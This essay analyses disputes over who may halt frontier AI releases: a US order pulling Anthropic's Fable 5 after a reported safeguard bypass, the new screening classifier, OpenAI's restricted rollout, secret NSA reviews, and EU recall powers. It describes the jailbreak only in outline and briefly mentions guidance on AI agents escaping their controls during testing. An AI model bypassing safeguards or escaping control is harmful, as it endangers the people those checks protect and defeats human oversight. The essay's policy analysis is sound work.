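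Anthropic accepted the finding but thought it unimportant. In its own tests, weaker models that were already public found the same vulnerabilities, and at least eight models, including its small Haiku 4.5, reproduced the code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. It had warned at launch that people would find some bypasses. It most wanted to prevent a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch and had not found one.

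The government's account is much less detailed. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. In remarks quoted by Transformer, unnamed officials told the news site Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. One said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

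Officials who spoke under their own names explained less. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's technology council, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had built a cyber weapon (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote afterwards that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). In these remarks, neither official addressed Anthropic's claim that other public models could do the same thing.

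### How access returned

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days and the shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 19, which is why published accounts differ by a day.

By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before, so the settlement had a downside for users. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic's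 post, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its tests were a reason to lift the order without a new classifier. But the government got the tests, the classifier, the promises and perhaps better defences of its own within the same 18 days, so outsiders can't tell which of them changed its mind. An official can therefore say that pressure made the product safer, while Anthropic can say that the government changed its mind once it had the facts.

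### What the dispute was about

Part of the disagreement was about information. On 12 June, Anthropic had only verbal evidence from the government and a report it believed had prompted the order, while officials may not have seen Anthropic's comparisons with other models. This part was the easiest to resolve, because both sides could have watched CAISI run the reported technique on several public models. If officials had withdrawn the order as soon as they saw weaker models match Fable 5, missing information would explain most of the dispute. The order stayed in force for more than two weeks, but the public record doesn't show when officials saw the comparison.

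The two sides may also have disagreed about how strongly a narrow bypass indicates that a system is harmful. Suppose, in the running example, that a harmful system always has such a bypass. A developer that expects one in 95% of harmless systems will raise its risk estimate only from 0.2% to 0.21%. A regulator that expects one in only 20% of harmless systems will raise its estimate from 3% to about 13%. Both updates are correct given each side's assumptions. The two sides could have tested those assumptions by forecasting, before launch, how many narrow bypasses outsiders would find in the first month and how many of those would grow into something worse.

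Anthropic mainly objected to the threshold for a recall. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified one, developers would have to stop releasing new models altogether. More tests of the bypass can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept.

The disagreement is also about which risk to count. Anthropic measured how much danger Fable 5 added to that from models already on the market. By that measure, a bypass adds no risk if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what those models already provide. This is sensible for one model at a time, but every developer can use the same argument. If three public models can each give an attacker the same dangerous help, withdrawing only one prevents no harm, but withdrawing all three would.

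The unnamed official's remark about hardening the government's defences suggests another disagreement, over timing. Suppose that a few weeks' work on those defences would cut the possible harm in the running example from 1,000 to 200, while the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9. The release threshold would rise from 1% to 4.5%. A regulator with a risk estimate of 3% would expect a loss of 20 from releasing today but a gain of 3 from releasing after the wait, even though its estimate had not changed. A developer with an estimate of 0.2% would also do better to wait if it counted all of the harm, because its expected gain would rise from 8 to 8.6. If it would pay for only 100 of the harm, it would expect 9.8 today and 8.8 later, and would want to release at once.

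A dated list of the defences that officials meant to strengthen would have made it possible to test this explanation. If it was the real reason for the order, the order should have ended when that work was finished, regardless of what Anthropic did to its classifier.

Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale could work like the warning signs in a loan contract, which shift control without dispute only if both sides have already agreed what they mean. But the first criterion favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, because a bypass scores low on it whenever weaker models can do the same. A government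 that worries about the total danger therefore has reason to want a role in drafting the scale.

The hardest part is separating each side's interests from its judgment of the risk. Anthropic stood to lose business during the shutdown, so its reading of the evidence needs checking. The administration was in a dispute with the company, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, 2026). Transformer found it hard to tell whether the order came from concern about safety or a wish to crush a company the government disliked.

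Officials initially acted only against Anthropic's models, though they also restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do what the Amazon report described. The initial difference in treatment therefore looks selective, unless officials were worried about something in Fable 5 that the report only hinted at.

### A request that worked like an order

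On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US administration, at the administration's request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes the administration approving customers one by one. OpenAI said this arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default but accepted it as a temporary step towards a wider release.

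The episode counts against the theory that hostility to Anthropic fully explains the June order, since OpenAI wasn't part of that quarrel. It doesn't refute the theory, because OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch. But that difference may not reflect hostility if, as the officials told Axios, Anthropic had already turned down a request.

OpenAI kept formal authority over the release, while the government had real authority over the list of customers. The government got its way because it might respond to a refusal by forcing a shutdown, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model the party without formal authority gets its way because it knows more. Suppose a forced shutdown would hurt a developer eight times as much as a two-week delay. The developer is then better off accepting a voluntary request if it thinks the chance of a shutdown after a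 refusal is above 12.5%. With Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI had good reason to think the chance was higher than that. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, likewise suspects that developers complied because resisting would have been worse for them.

A gradual release may suit both a worried regulator and a confident developer, but if the government picks the customers, it also decides which companies get a new tool before their competitors. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups to be left out, because they have no standing to negotiate.

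### A voluntary review with secret rules

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 appeared. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.

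The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance, so the developer keeps formal authority over release. The NSA director has formal authority only over the label. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), nevertheless concludes that the administration seems to want much the same result as mandatory approval. De Mooy points out that an executive order can't by itself force companies to hand over their models. The Fable 5 case suggests that compulsion may be unnecessary, since a developer that refuses a review knows the government can later use export controls against the model.

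According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the agencies met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to all models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little of the framework. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described the framework as unpublished and called the system de facto licensing.

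The case for some secrecy is that attackers could learn from a published test of cyber capabilities which abilities matter most, and developers could train their models to score just below the limit. But De Mooy notes that the government has long published export-control thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could therefore tell whether the rules applied to it without learning how officials would test its product.

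Secrecy also puts some developers at a disadvantage. Henry and Ottaviani found that both sides gain when the regulator commits in advance to a fixed standard, but a developer can't rely on a standard it hasn't read. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have mostly read the secret standard, while open-source developers largely missed the preview.

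Mingyan Liu raises a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the standards while the agencies keep the final decision.

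De Mooy is more concerned about what happens when time runs out. She would set a maximum period for the review and let the release go ahead when it ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Developers could appeal to another authority. In the running example, a regulator that still estimated the risk at 3% when the period ended would have to justify a block in writing or accept an expected loss of 20. That is fair if the regulator has had the access and staff to finish its tests, but it is dangerous if the developer can stall until the period ends.

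### Developers that stop themselves

A developer can also hold back its own system. According to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of development. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic held both formal and real authority over the decision. The case can't show what happens when a developer is confident and wrong, because Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards.

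The announcement followed recent delays at OpenAI. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times's *‘Beyond our control’* (2026).

The main weakness of self-restraint is that a company that stops puts itself at a disadvantage, while a more optimistic rival can release a similar system anyway. Amodei therefore asked Congress to let the government halt models that have become too powerful to contain easily, and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train successors. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to want it as well as a safety one.

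The administration had meanwhile moved towards leaving the decision with developers. In October, three federal agencies issued voluntary advice on handling incidents in which AI agents escape their controls during training or testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (2026), the agencies advise developers to start or resume a deployment only if their senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

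A presidential task force set up on 4 October 2026 has until about 1 February 2027 to recommend how to oversee AI, and it is considering mandatory incident reports (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). In Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Lori Trahan was redrafting a bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. A business leaders' group wanted the government to have the power to halt catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

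### A written power to withdraw

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to impose these fines was due to apply from August 2026. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it with help from independent experts. It can open a dialogue with the provider before making a request, and can make the provider's safety commitments binding.

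The Commission therefore has formal authority under a public statute. This is close to what Anthropic said was missing in June, when it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. The Commission's practical authority depends on its evaluators, who will tend to rely on the developer's account if they can't repeat or challenge the developer's tests. The Act doesn't require general approval before release, so the Commission may not act until a model is already in use. And it can remove a model only from the European market, which leaves much of the risk in place if an accident elsewhere could harm people in Europe.

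### Evaluators without a veto

Outside evaluators, including the testers who examined Fable 5 before launch, often get to examine a model without any right to stop it. The six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to aim for an independent committee of each company's board to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the announced milestones lets an auditor block a release. Amodei's proposal would go further by placing independent assessors inside companies with the same access as employees, but would leave the power to ban a model with a regulator.

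The developer keeps formal authority in these arrangements, and usually real authority too. An evaluator can still change the outcome if its findings reach somebody who can act on them. Amazon's researchers had no authority over Fable 5, but the government learned of their report, and the model was offline three days after its launch. Public reports can have a similar effect by informing customers, insurers and legislators. CAISI used to publish its assessments of models, but according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told it to stop days after Trump signed the June order.
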